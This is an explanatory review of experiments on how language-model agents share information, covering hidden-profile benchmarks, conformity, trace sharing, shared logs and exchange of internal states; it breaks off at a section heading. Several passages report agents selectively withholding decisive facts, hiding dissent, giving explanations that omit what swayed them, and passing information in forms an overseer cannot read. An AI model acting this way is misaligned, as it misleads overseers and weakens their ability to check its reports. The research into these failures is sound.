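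Stasser and Titus's explanation is that people mention only some of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each member of a group of four independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is usually the wrong one. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups of three talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

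People also forget. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, lists information overload and biased recall among the reasons that groups fail. A language model has its briefing in its context every time it responds, so forgetting should matter much less.

### Four facts and three destinations

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents leading a village must decide where to evacuate after heavy rain. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

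| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. The hotels have supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck. |
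| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. The school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | Nothing |

The right answer is North Hill, by the driveway. Agent 1's fact sounds reassuring on its own, because the bridge is still above water, but combined with agent 2's fact it means the bridge is about to flood. Agent 3's and agent 4's facts together suggest that the fire has cut off the tunnel. As in the two-coin example, most of the facts' value comes from combining them.

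Only two of the six possible pairs of agents can rule out a destination by combining their facts. Even three facts are not enough to choose correctly. If agent 4 shares nothing, the group can reject West City, but East Town still looks better than a school that lacks privacy and is next to a mudslide. If each of the four facts had an independent 80% chance of being shared, all four would be shared only 41% of the time, so a group that shared most of what it knew would still usually choose wrongly.

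### The benchmark and its scores

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from experiments on people. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, write 200 more. GPT-4.1 agents attempted each of these without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with divided facts. The researchers kept the 57 tasks that agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with divided facts.

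This filter ensures that agents need each other, but it also means that one model wrote the tasks, chose the right answers and vetted them. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to make every fact necessary, but the filter didn't check this, and they ran no tests with only one fact missing.

The researchers then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, all from 2025 or earlier, with ten sessions per task. In their results, published in 2026, an average of 30.1% of agents chose the right option after discussing divided facts, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 22% of its agents were right before discussion and 67.1% were right after, while a single agent with all the facts was right 98.1% of the time. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well alone didn't reliably do well in groups.

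Li and colleagues also tested people on the three tasks the researchers had written. They recruited 96 people online between March and August 2025 and split them into 24 groups of four. The groups had 15 minutes to chat, and each person earned a dollar for a right answer, plus another if the whole group was right.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups (2025) | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
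| GPT-4.1 (published 2026) | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts but worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks.

Unlike the students in 1985, the agents don't know that their facts may differ from the others', which makes their task harder. Their instructions also limit each message to one or two sentences, so an agent with eight facts has to choose which to mention, and it can't tell which fact only it knows.

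### Do agents fail to tell, or fail to ask?

Li and colleagues conclude that agents can use facts once someone discloses them, but that they don't consider what others might know and so don't ask. The evidence is strong for the first claim and weaker for the second.

One experiment tested whether the agents failed because they didn't share what they knew, by adding everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. A separate agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped much less, raising the scores to 24.1% and 71.3%, because a summary can't contain a fact that nobody has mentioned. The low starting scores are puzzling, since GPT-4.1 scored about 34% on the whole benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0%. The size of the improvement may therefore depend on which tasks were in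 the sample or how the baseline was run. Still, faulty reasoning can explain few of the failures, because both models scored above 90% once all the information was shared.

On the three tasks that people also did, telling agents that others know different things raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to only 36.7%, so failing to realise this is probably not the agents' main problem. An instruction to share all information raised the score to 46.7%, well short of 73.3%. The limit on message length may explain part of the remaining gap, since few agents can fit eight facts into two sentences.

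The most successful practical remedy also relied on agents telling each other what they knew, and did not require them to ask questions. In two rounds of exchange, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks rose to 80.0%, and the scores of two Gemini models rose to 72.7% and 74.3%. The direct evidence about asking comes from the transcripts. Stronger models probed for missing facts and made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me", while weaker ones quickly agreed on East Town.

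Longer discussion didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that the fall at 20 rounds could be due to chance. Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent seems to help groups that would otherwise agree too soon and to disrupt those that already share facts well.

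Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's score by 35 points with three agents, 25 with four, 6 with five, 20 with six and less than 1 with seven. The groups of five, six and seven each had only five tasks. The tasks were also designed so that each extra agent held another fact the group needed. If each agent mentioned its fact 70% of the time, all the facts would come up in 34% of groups of three but only 8% of groups of seven. Larger groups could therefore do worse even if each agent were just as likely to share its fact.

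### Agreeing in public

An agent can also have the right answer and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c, and then also adopts it privately with probability a. If the agent speaks up instead, the dissent leads others to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which they move towards the right answer. In each round, the group of agents that are right loses a fraction c × a of its members and gains (1 − c) × γ, so it grows only if

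c < γ / (γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.55. The minority at first grows by 16% a round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they hide it 70% of the time.

In August and September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues ran nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a new hiring task and adapted versions of HiddenBench and two other benchmarks. In each of three rounds, an agent posted a recommendation and at most one of its private facts. The researchers also asked separately for an answer that no other agent would see. On the hiring task, HiddenBench and medical cases, groups gained less from discussion the further c was above their own threshold. On questions that required several steps of reading, the relationship was unclear.

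Telling agents to state their honest answer even if no other agent agreed reduced hidden disagreement, and telling them that the team valued agreement increased it. When the researchers forced every agent that disagreed to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost vanished. Forcing agents to state their private answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the others already gave much the same answers in public and private.

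These measurements can't fully separate conformity from persuasion. If an agent switches to the majority's answer because another agent posted a good fact, the method still counts the change as hidden disagreement followed by private adoption. The model also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start. Those recoveries happened when agents shared their private facts, a process the model leaves out.

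On the hiring task, groups gained more from discussion when the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. Models that reasoned first were more willing to dissent and made better use of the facts already shared, but they tended to disclose facts that supported their own answer and withhold facts that pointed to the right answer. Stasser and Titus had proposed the same bias in people. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often. An overseer who reads only the reasoning models' messages may see a consistent, well-supported case for the wrong answer. The overseer would have to compare the messages with each agent's briefing to notice what was missing.

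### Drawing the facts out

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (August 2026) tested a controller, a program outside the group that prompts the agents. After each message, it collects every agent's probabilities and estimates how much the agents disagree and whether the message added anything new. It then chooses which agent speaks next and gives it an instruction, such as to challenge the leading answer or to give a relevant fact that no agent has mentioned.

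The best controller, which used fixed rules, averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's score rose from 43.1% to 100%, above the 95.4% it scored as a single agent with all the facts. The most important instruction asked agents who had said little for their most telling facts.

This supports the idea that asking helps, though the agents also learn from the controller's requests that unshared facts exist, which the original task conceals. The controller tries every possible instruction before choosing one, so each turn takes several times as much computation. The controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45, so they probably come from 45 of the 65 tasks, in which case they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

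Developers can also train agents to share. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, did this with a simple game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team must find the option with the highest total. They score a message by how much it reduces

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(right option | what agent i knows),

where the sum runs over all the agents. If a rating raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits. A repeated rating is worth nothing, and an invented one incurs a penalty. A question earns what a truthful answer to it would be worth.

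In results from October 2026, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score on HiddenBench from 64.2% to 75.0%, and the share of private facts that its agents disclosed from 68.5% to 74.3%. Training on the team's final result alone gave a score of 67.3%. Chen and colleagues also tried having each untrained agent write a private note about its teammates' beliefs before speaking, which targets the failure that Li and colleagues describe. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 68.9%, barely changed Qwen3-4B's and slightly lowered Gemma-3-4B's. All three changes were within the variation between runs, so prompting agents to think about what others know does not seem to be enough.

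The untrained score of 64.2% is surprising, because Babu and colleagues report 14.9% for the same model after discussion and 63.1% when one agent had all the facts. Chen and colleagues let agents reason at length before their final vote, then scored the majority's answer. Their agents did about as well with divided facts as Babu and colleagues' agents did with all the facts, so much of the gap between 64.2% and 14.9% probably comes from how the agents answered rather than how well they shared facts. Scores from different set-ups can't be used to measure progress from one month to the next.

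Untrained Qwen3-4B groups disclosed only 24.5% of their private facts but scored 64.6%. Either the count misses facts that agents conveyed indirectly, or many HiddenBench tasks need fewer facts than intended. The second explanation is plausible because the filter didn't test for it. If it is correct, a wrong answer is weaker evidence that a fact was missing.

### From short discussions to long work

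The agents in all these experiments exchanged messages but not reasoning traces. An agent's trace may well mention a private fact that its message leaves out, so sharing traces might solve part of the problem.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) divides data among agents that must compute one answer from all of it, which is closer to practical work. When Chen and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-8B on it, the score rose from 63.5% to 68.9%. The share of agents that listed all their own data rose from 55.3% to 65.4%, and fewer messages gave only a running result. Listing the data also helps an overseer, who can check it against its source instead of repeating the calculation to check a bare total.

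A hidden profile differs from a long project in ways that affect both the failure and its remedies. HiddenBench includes only tasks on which agents fail alone, so 30.1% is not an estimate of how often working teams fail. Its groups are also guaranteed to have enough facts to settle the question. A team repairing a large program has no such guarantee and has to find its facts by running tests and reading files. One agent may see the decisive line in a log hours before anyone knows that it matters. Disclosing everything works well when each agent has eight facts, but a day's logs from each agent would be too much for the others to read. On the other hand, an agent with tools can open the log itself without waiting for a colleague to mention it. Short discussions with fixed briefings can't show which of these differences matters more, and they provide little evidence about teams that share discoveries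 on open-ended tasks, where nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

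## Experiments in which agents read each other's written reasoning

Groups in the hidden-profile experiments failed mainly because agents left decisive facts out of short messages. An agent that reads more of another's reasoning gets more of those facts, but it also gets more mistakes and abandoned ideas, which it has to distinguish from the facts.

### Answers and arguments exchanged in rounds

The best-known method is debate, in which copies of a model discuss a question in rounds before they vote. Du and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as an alternative to a simple vote. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) say that such discussions greatly improve factual accuracy on some tasks, but that better prompting of a single agent can cancel the advantage. Later results, including those of Choi and colleagues, are mixed. According to Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026),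 in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, debate often does no better than one agent reasoning step by step, although it uses far more computation. Groups can also defer to a wrong majority, or compromise between an agent that knows the subject and one that doesn't. A debate gives an overseer every response from every round, usually with reasons, but not the reasoning traces behind them.

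Deference is easiest to study when peers send only their answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark for deference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions that ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to multi-step logic. They showed each model the answers of seven invented peers, who all chose the same wrong option, and counted how often the model gave up its own answer for theirs. Models that had to answer at once did so 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for models that reasoned first. The first figure falls to about 11% without one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which gave in 40.8% of the time. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people gave in about 32% of the time.

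Soffer and colleagues found that meaningless group labels changed how often models conformed. When models were told they belonged to Group Blue and answered without reasoning first, they followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and a wrong majority from Group Green 4.2% of the time. In Asch's experiments with people, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to 5.5%. For the language models, a correct ally from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%, averaged over three kinds of label. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned first. In a further test without reasoning, describing the peers as safety-aligned raised conformity to 19.6%, so an attacker might gain influence over a group by claiming good credentials.

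Deferring to seven peers can be reasonable. If each is independently right two times in three on a yes-or-no question, the odds that their unanimous answer is right are 128 to 1. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so their results can't show whether reasoning makes a model more discerning or just more stubborn. They cite 2026 work by Qu and colleagues in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus, which suggests that stubbornness explains at least part of the effect.

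An overseer who read the log of such an exchange would see eight matching answers and no sign that one agent had changed its mind. Asking the agents to explain their answers may not help, because models' explanations often omit the social cue that swayed them. Collecting each agent's first answer separately, which is the remedy for cascades, would preserve evidence of the change. Soffer and colleagues also recommend this to improve accuracy.

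### Whole traces, misleading and helpful

A debate message usually presents a finished argument, whereas a trace may stop halfway or pursue a bad idea for pages. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models can continue from such material. They put text from elsewhere into a model's trace and let the model carry on as if it had written everything itself. In symbols, the model M produces the rest of the trace and the answer from

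M(· | q, r₁, r₂),

where q is the question, r₁ is the model's own reasoning so far, and r₂ is the inserted text.

The first test measures recovery from misleading text. It uses only questions that the model can answer alone, and r₂ is the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question. A model that simply continues r₂ will therefore get the answer wrong. On maths questions that all 15 models had solved eight times out of eight, the models answered correctly 74.9% of the time after the interruption. On coding questions, the average for 14 of the models was 59.1%.

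Skill at maths did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on ordinary maths tests, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, about a twentieth of the size, averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Interruptions did the most damage at the start of a trace, where models usually restate the question. When Li and Goyal left that first paragraph in place, all but two of the models recovered more than 83.5% of the time. Repeating the question first may therefore help developers who paste one agent's trace into another's context.

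The second test measures whether a model can use correct but unfinished reasoning. It uses questions that the model solves at most once in eight attempts and begins the trace with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, leaving r₁ empty. Five of the 15 models were too good at the maths questions to be tested this way. Of the other ten, none solved more than 9.2% of the questions that all ten had found too hard. With questions chosen separately for each model, the best score was 35.0%. These scores overstate how well the models completed the reasoning, because 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the right answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and continued with a wrong approach. On coding questions, seven models scored between 20.9% and 47.3%.

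Both tests present the inserted text as the model's own thinking. An agent that read the same text under another agent's name might be less likely to accept it. But reasoning about an unrelated question should be easier to dismiss than a plausible error about the question being asked. The results apply most directly to systems that splice several models' text into one trace, and to open-weight models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters.

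Li and Goyal also found that training affects recovery. They trained small models on traces with correct answers from three larger models. The small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less often than the others, although they scored similarly on ordinary questions. Li and Goyal then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for right answers. This raised recovery by 15 to 29 points and ordinary scores by only 5 to 8. They suggest that the models learned to recover because their own attempts often went wrong, while the traces they had trained on showed only successful attempts.

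A spliced trace reads like one agent's reasoning, so an overseer may blame the wrong model for an error unless the system marks the source of each passage. An overseer might also be able to correct an agent by inserting a sentence into its trace. But a model that is good at ignoring distractions may ignore the correction too, and the second test suggests that even helpful text often makes no difference.

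### Traces that agents read as they are written

Agents can also read each other's traces token by token, as in the Group Think method of Hsu and colleagues. In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for lists such as 100 male names and scored a group by

min(1, number of different names / 100).

At first, N agents progressed roughly N times as fast as one. Their instructions were only to avoid duplicating each other's work, but they divided it up, and some moved on to ancient Greek and Roman names or to Chinese and Japanese ones. In a second test, the agents had to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a five-point network, and four agents took half as long as one. In a third test, one agent stalled far short of a complete program, while groups of four or more came close to finishing it.

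Agents that couldn't read each other's reasoning did about as well as those that could when each agent could generate only a few tokens. With more tokens or more agents, the agents that couldn't read each other's reasoning repeated more of each other's work and fell behind. These tasks suit the method because they divide easily, and the scores count correct pieces anywhere in the group's traces. The scores don't show what happens when one agent's mistake misleads the rest.

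Rodionov and colleagues tried a similar method on competition mathematics, where it is less obvious how to share the work. Copies of one model, with names like Alice and Bob, read from a common KV cache. Each worker sees its contents in this order:

1. the task, followed by every paragraph that any worker has finished
2. the paragraphs that the other workers are still writing
3. the paragraph that it is writing itself

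When Alice finishes a paragraph, the program moves it to the end of the shared history, under a header with her name and a step number. About every thousand tokens, the program also inserts a question into one worker's text, asking whether that worker is doing redundant work. Models often kept following their own reasoning and missed another worker's solution or correction, but they usually noticed it when asked directly.

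Alice and Bob see the same blocks of text in different orders, which causes a technical problem because the stored numbers depend on position. Recomputing them for each reader would make the cost of a step grow with the cube of the number of workers. The program avoids this by using a property of rotation. A transformer compares a query q at position i with a key k at position j by rotating each through an angle proportional to its position and taking their dot product. If R(i) is the rotation for position i, then

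R(i)q · R(j)k = R(i − j)q · k.

The program can therefore leave each stored block where it is and rotate only the reader's current query.

On one graphics card, a compressed version of the model QwQ-32B took 417 seconds to write 8,192 tokens with one worker, 228 with two and 121 with four. These figures count every worker's tokens, so the group finishes a problem sooner only if the workers avoid repeating each other. On 817 maths problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that groups reached a given accuracy in fewer consecutive steps than one worker. The groups also did better than two workers who reasoned separately and pooled their traces at the end. Rodionov and colleagues also report that a single worker with a limit of 16,384 tokens scored 89.65% on 512 of these problems, so the main benefit of a group is probably a shorter wait.

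They also varied how much the workers could see and had GPT-4o rate the collaboration from 1 to 6. Workers that saw each other's finished paragraphs scored higher than workers that saw nothing, and those that also saw unfinished paragraphs scored higher still. The ratings measure coordination rather than accuracy. Two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3-4B, lost track of the task. Qwen3-14B stopped improving on physics problems after about 4,096 tokens because it corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some correct ones with wrong ones.

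The shared history shows an overseer who wrote each paragraph and the order in which the workers finished them. But a paragraph enters the history only when it is complete, so if Alice changed course because of half a sentence of Bob's, the history wouldn't show it. One version of Group Think could fill this gap. It reserves a range of position numbers for each agent, such as 111 to 160 for the first and 171 to 220 for the second, but adds tokens to the cache in the order the agents write them. A log of each token's position and order would let an overseer replay the exchange.

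### A shared log of discoveries

Park and colleagues gave agents much longer tasks and a way to measure their own progress. The agents have identical instructions, no assigned roles and no coordinator. Each claims a numbered folder, declares an approach, and changes it if an agent with a lower number has already chosen the same one. It then works in a private folder and posts findings, failed ideas and the score of every attempt to shared files. An agent may adopt another's approach if that approach has clearly scored better, its own is stuck, or time is running out. Even then, it must keep some real difference until the end. Agents therefore read only what others choose to post, not their full traces.

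The first task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so Park and colleagues used an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to leave room for improvement. They ran 64 solo trials and 20 trials of each team size on each of 25 games. Teams of three solved 4.6% of games, about as many as the best of 13 independent agents (4.7%) and more than the best of three (1.4%). Teams of five solved 8.0%, about as many as the best of 33 independent agents (8.1%) and more than the best of five (2.2%).

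These averages come from only four games. If s of the 64 solo trials succeed, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a success is

1 − C(64 − s, k) / C(64, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Applying this formula with k = 33 gives the last column of the table.

| Game | Team of 5 | Best of 5 independent agents | Best of 33 independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
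| FT09 | 100% | 40% | 99% |
| LP85 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| AR25 | 20% | 8% | 52% |
| SB26 | 15% | 8% | 52% |
| The other 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five communicating agents and 33 independent ones had nearly the same average but different strengths. The team often solved LP85, which no solo agent managed in 64 attempts, while the independent agents were more likely to solve AR25 and SB26. The independent agents used 4.9 times as many output tokens as the team. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves didn't match the team on LP85 or SB26, so the team's advantage didn't come just from having more moves.

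Two other features of the set-up may have helped the teams. The program paused any agent that got too far ahead of its teammates, which let the others catch up. The team prompt also told agents to change methods after three attempts without progress and to keep working until time ran out. Park and colleagues describe this prompt as an addition to the task's own instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt's advice rather than from communication.

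The second task was to write a program that packs irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 60 solo agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so both groups had the same total working time. The best team scored 0.945, meaning the tiles filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average. The best solo agent scored 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894.

The winning team's messages show how its members built on each other's work. The first agent proposed placing each tile where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and hardly raised the score. The second rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a tile. This took the score past 0.90. The third also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. A one-line rationale was enough to pass on the idea,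 but most of the improvement came from the second agent's engineering.

In the third task, agents had to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461. The team's program passed by only one image in 10,000, and both the team and the independent agents could repeatedly check their accuracy on the test images, so it may do slightly worse on new digits. The size of the team's advantage is uncertain because only one team was tested.

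The log of this run is unusually useful to an overseer because an agent that adopted an idea recorded what it had taken, from whom, and the measured result that justified the choice. In the last stages, the first agent combined its own network with the second agent's more compact scoring layer and reached 1,959 bytes. The second agent then adopted the combination and saved another two bytes by reordering some parameters. An overseer could follow these steps without reading any traces. However, the log contains only what the agents decided to post. Park and colleagues analysed the traces of the packing run with the help of another model, Claude Opus 5, to reconstruct what happened in it.

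### A library distilled from many traces

In the experiments described so far, agents share reasoning about a problem they are all working on. In *Federation over Text*, the agents work on different problems, and each sends a server a distilled trace, which is a short account of its reusable techniques. The server groups traces that describe similar skills, looks for connections between them, and writes a library of general insights for the agents to use in the next round. One trace can contribute to several insights, so a technique from mathematics may also appear in an insight about chemistry.

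The paper compares this library with two simpler kinds of sharing, in which agents look up relevant material from earlier work. Both use the same budget of 4,096 tokens per lookup. The first two columns give results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on office and web tasks, and the last two give results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. None of the material came from these tasks.

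| What the agent could use | New PinchBench tasks | ClawEval | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.7 | 56.5 | 43.3 | 53.5 |
| Raw traces | 62.4 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 48.3 |
| Distilled traces | 75.8 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 60.3 |
| The merged library | 92.2 | 74.7 | 56.7 | 69.0 |

Raw traces made agents worse on all four sets of tasks. On the tasks they came from, however, the traces raised scores from 84.1% to 87.0% in one case and from 2.5% to 5.3% in another. A raw trace is full of details about one problem, which are useful if the agent meets that problem again and distracting otherwise. Distilling removes many of these details, and merging removes more.

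Merging also seems to filter out errors. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received every distilled trace from the weaker Gemini model, its score on new PinchBench tasks fell from 84.7% to 69.4%. When it received a library made by the same Gemini model instead, it scored 87.4%. The library for mathematics and science came from 2,500 agents working on Humanity's Last Exam, a test on which the Gemini model alone scored 2.5%. Nearly all of these agents must have reached wrong answers, and nobody told the server which were right. A wrong answer can still involve a sound technique, and a technique that appears in many traces is less likely to be one agent's mistake. Combining work from different agents also helped on the office and web tasks. When each agent built a library from its own work alone, the score on new PinchBench tasks was 77.4% instead of 92.2%.

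The libraries averaged about 25 insights, so an overseer can read a whole library in a few minutes. Checking where an insight came from is harder, because the agents don't share their raw traces or problems. This helps protect privacy, since an attack designed to reconstruct the agents' original instructions from the distilled traces recovered little of the text. But an overseer who wanted to know why a library contained bad advice would need the raw traces and a record of which ones the server had merged. In some tests, agents marked the insights that had helped them most, which at least shows where an insight was used.

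### Feedback, computation and independent errors

Park and colleagues explain the success of their teams with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m improvements, one after another, and agent i would take time Xᵢⱼ to find improvement j. With k independent agents, the task is complete when the fastest has made every improvement alone. A communicating team moves on as soon as any member finds the next one. The two completion times are

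T(independent) = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ and T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

An agent that needs one hour for the first step of a task and five for the second takes six hours alone, as does an agent that needs five hours and then one. If each does the step it is faster at, they finish the task in two hours.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of steps. Park and colleagues assume that search times follow an exponential distribution, so an agent that has searched for a long time is no closer to success than one that has just started. For four agents, 20 steps, and half the time a single agent would need on average, their bounds imply that the team finishes with probability at least 99.8%, while the chance that any independent agent finishes is at most 8.4%. With only one step, the two methods take the same time.

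The model depends on the assumption that agents can recognise an improvement when they see one. The games, the packing task and the digit task all give scores during the work, but many practical tasks don't. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that use a command line, the official test runs only at the end. Single agents solved 52.5% of the tasks, teams of two solved 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The last figure favours the independent agents, because in practice somebody would have to know which of the two results to keep. The gap between that figure and the teams' result is fewer than two tasks, so it is better evidence that communication added little than that it did harm. Park and colleagues suggest that missing feedback also explains why debate often fails, since agents that can't measure which answer is better may abandon the right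 one.

Communication also uses computation before it brings any benefit. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens. In the digit task, the team trailed for about the first hour. When five agents had to share the moves normally allowed to one, they did worse than a single agent on both games that Park and colleagues tried. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues found that communicating agents had no clear advantage when each could write only a little.

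Finally, agents have to keep making different mistakes. If k agents copy each other so closely that they act like g separate searchers, the team's average time in Park and colleagues' model rises from m/(kλ) to m/(gλ), where λ is the rate at which one agent finds improvements. Five agents that all pursue the same idea are no faster than one. The rules about separate folders and lasting differences are meant to prevent this, but in the digit task, three agents still switched to the fourth's design within ten minutes. The switch worked out well because the design had a measured score and the agents went on to improve different parts of it.

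A misleading score could mislead a whole team. In one Terminal-Bench task, agents have to set up a mailing list. The check available while they work tests whether people can subscribe, but the final test also covers whether announcements arrive and whether people can unsubscribe. A team that relied on the first check could repeatedly log its progress as verified even if the list didn't deliver any mail.

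## Experiments in which agents exchange internal states instead of text

In all the experiments described so far, agents could use each other's work only after a model had put it into words. Even the workers in Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, which shared a KV cache, used it to read each other's written paragraphs. Since 2025, several teams have had agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, hoping to save time and lose less information.

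### What a written message leaves out

A model writes each token in two steps. From its last hidden state h it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

softmax(h · W_out),

where W_out is a learned table with one column per token. The program then picks a single token. Suppose the hall agent has written "The best day is the" and gives the 4th a probability of 50%, the 17th 45% and the 23rd 5%. If the program picks "4th", nothing in the message shows that the 17th came close. The agent could add a sentence about it, but that takes more time to write and read.

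Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, argue that some of the loss happens earlier. They cite evidence that a model attaches facts to the names in its input about halfway through its layers, and that the last layers keep mainly what helps to predict the next word. They also describe an earlier method by Pham and colleagues that sends a blend of embeddings in place of one token. In the example, the blend would be

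0.5 × e(4th) + 0.45 × e(17th) + 0.05 × e(23rd),

where e is a token's embedding.

A written message can include everything the sender has read, since the hall agent could paste in the whole calendar. But the receiver would have to process the calendar again, and it wouldn't get any conclusions the hall agent had reached but not written down.

### How one agent reads another's cache

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, has 36 layers. The token "17th" enters the first layer as an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Each layer produces a new hidden state of the same length that incorporates more of the surrounding text. Each layer also computes the token's keys and values, which go into the KV cache. A key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this token, and a value determines what they get from it.

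Suppose that the hall agent, A, has read a calendar of 500 tokens, and that the speaker agent, B, runs on the same model. The program puts A's keys and values in front of B's at every layer:

K = [K_A ; K_B] and V = [V_A ; V_B].

For its next token, B computes a query q and compares it with every stored key. The weight on position i, and the result, are

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d) and output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ,

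where d is the length of a key. If the scaled score q · k / √d is 3 for A's key for "17th", 1 for A's key for "4th", and 0 for two tokens of B's own, the weights are 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. B's result then comes mostly from a value that A computed. The same thing happens in many attention heads at every layer, and neither agent has to write anything about the 17th.

The keys and values cached for a piece of text also depend on the text before it. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when they stayed in the cache. The question's own keys and values had therefore kept most of the benefit of the examples. This means an overseer could know which tokens a transmitted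 cache covered without knowing everything that had influenced it.

Caches are large. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) put the cache of Qwen3-8B at 144 KiB per token, or 73,728 two-byte numbers.

| What the hall agent sends | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| "The hall is free on the 4th, the 17th and the 23rd" | none | 50 bytes |
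| One hidden state | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| The last layer's hidden states for the whole calendar | 2 million | 4 megabytes |
| The KV cache for the whole calendar | 37 million | 74 megabytes |

Sending this cache takes about two seconds over a 300-megabit-per-second Wi-Fi link, and less than a fifth of a millisecond between graphics cards linked at 450 gigabytes per second. A small model tested by Fu and colleagues took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, so it could write the sentence in well under a second. Sending caches is therefore most likely to save time when both agents run in the same data centre.

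### Sending activations and hidden states

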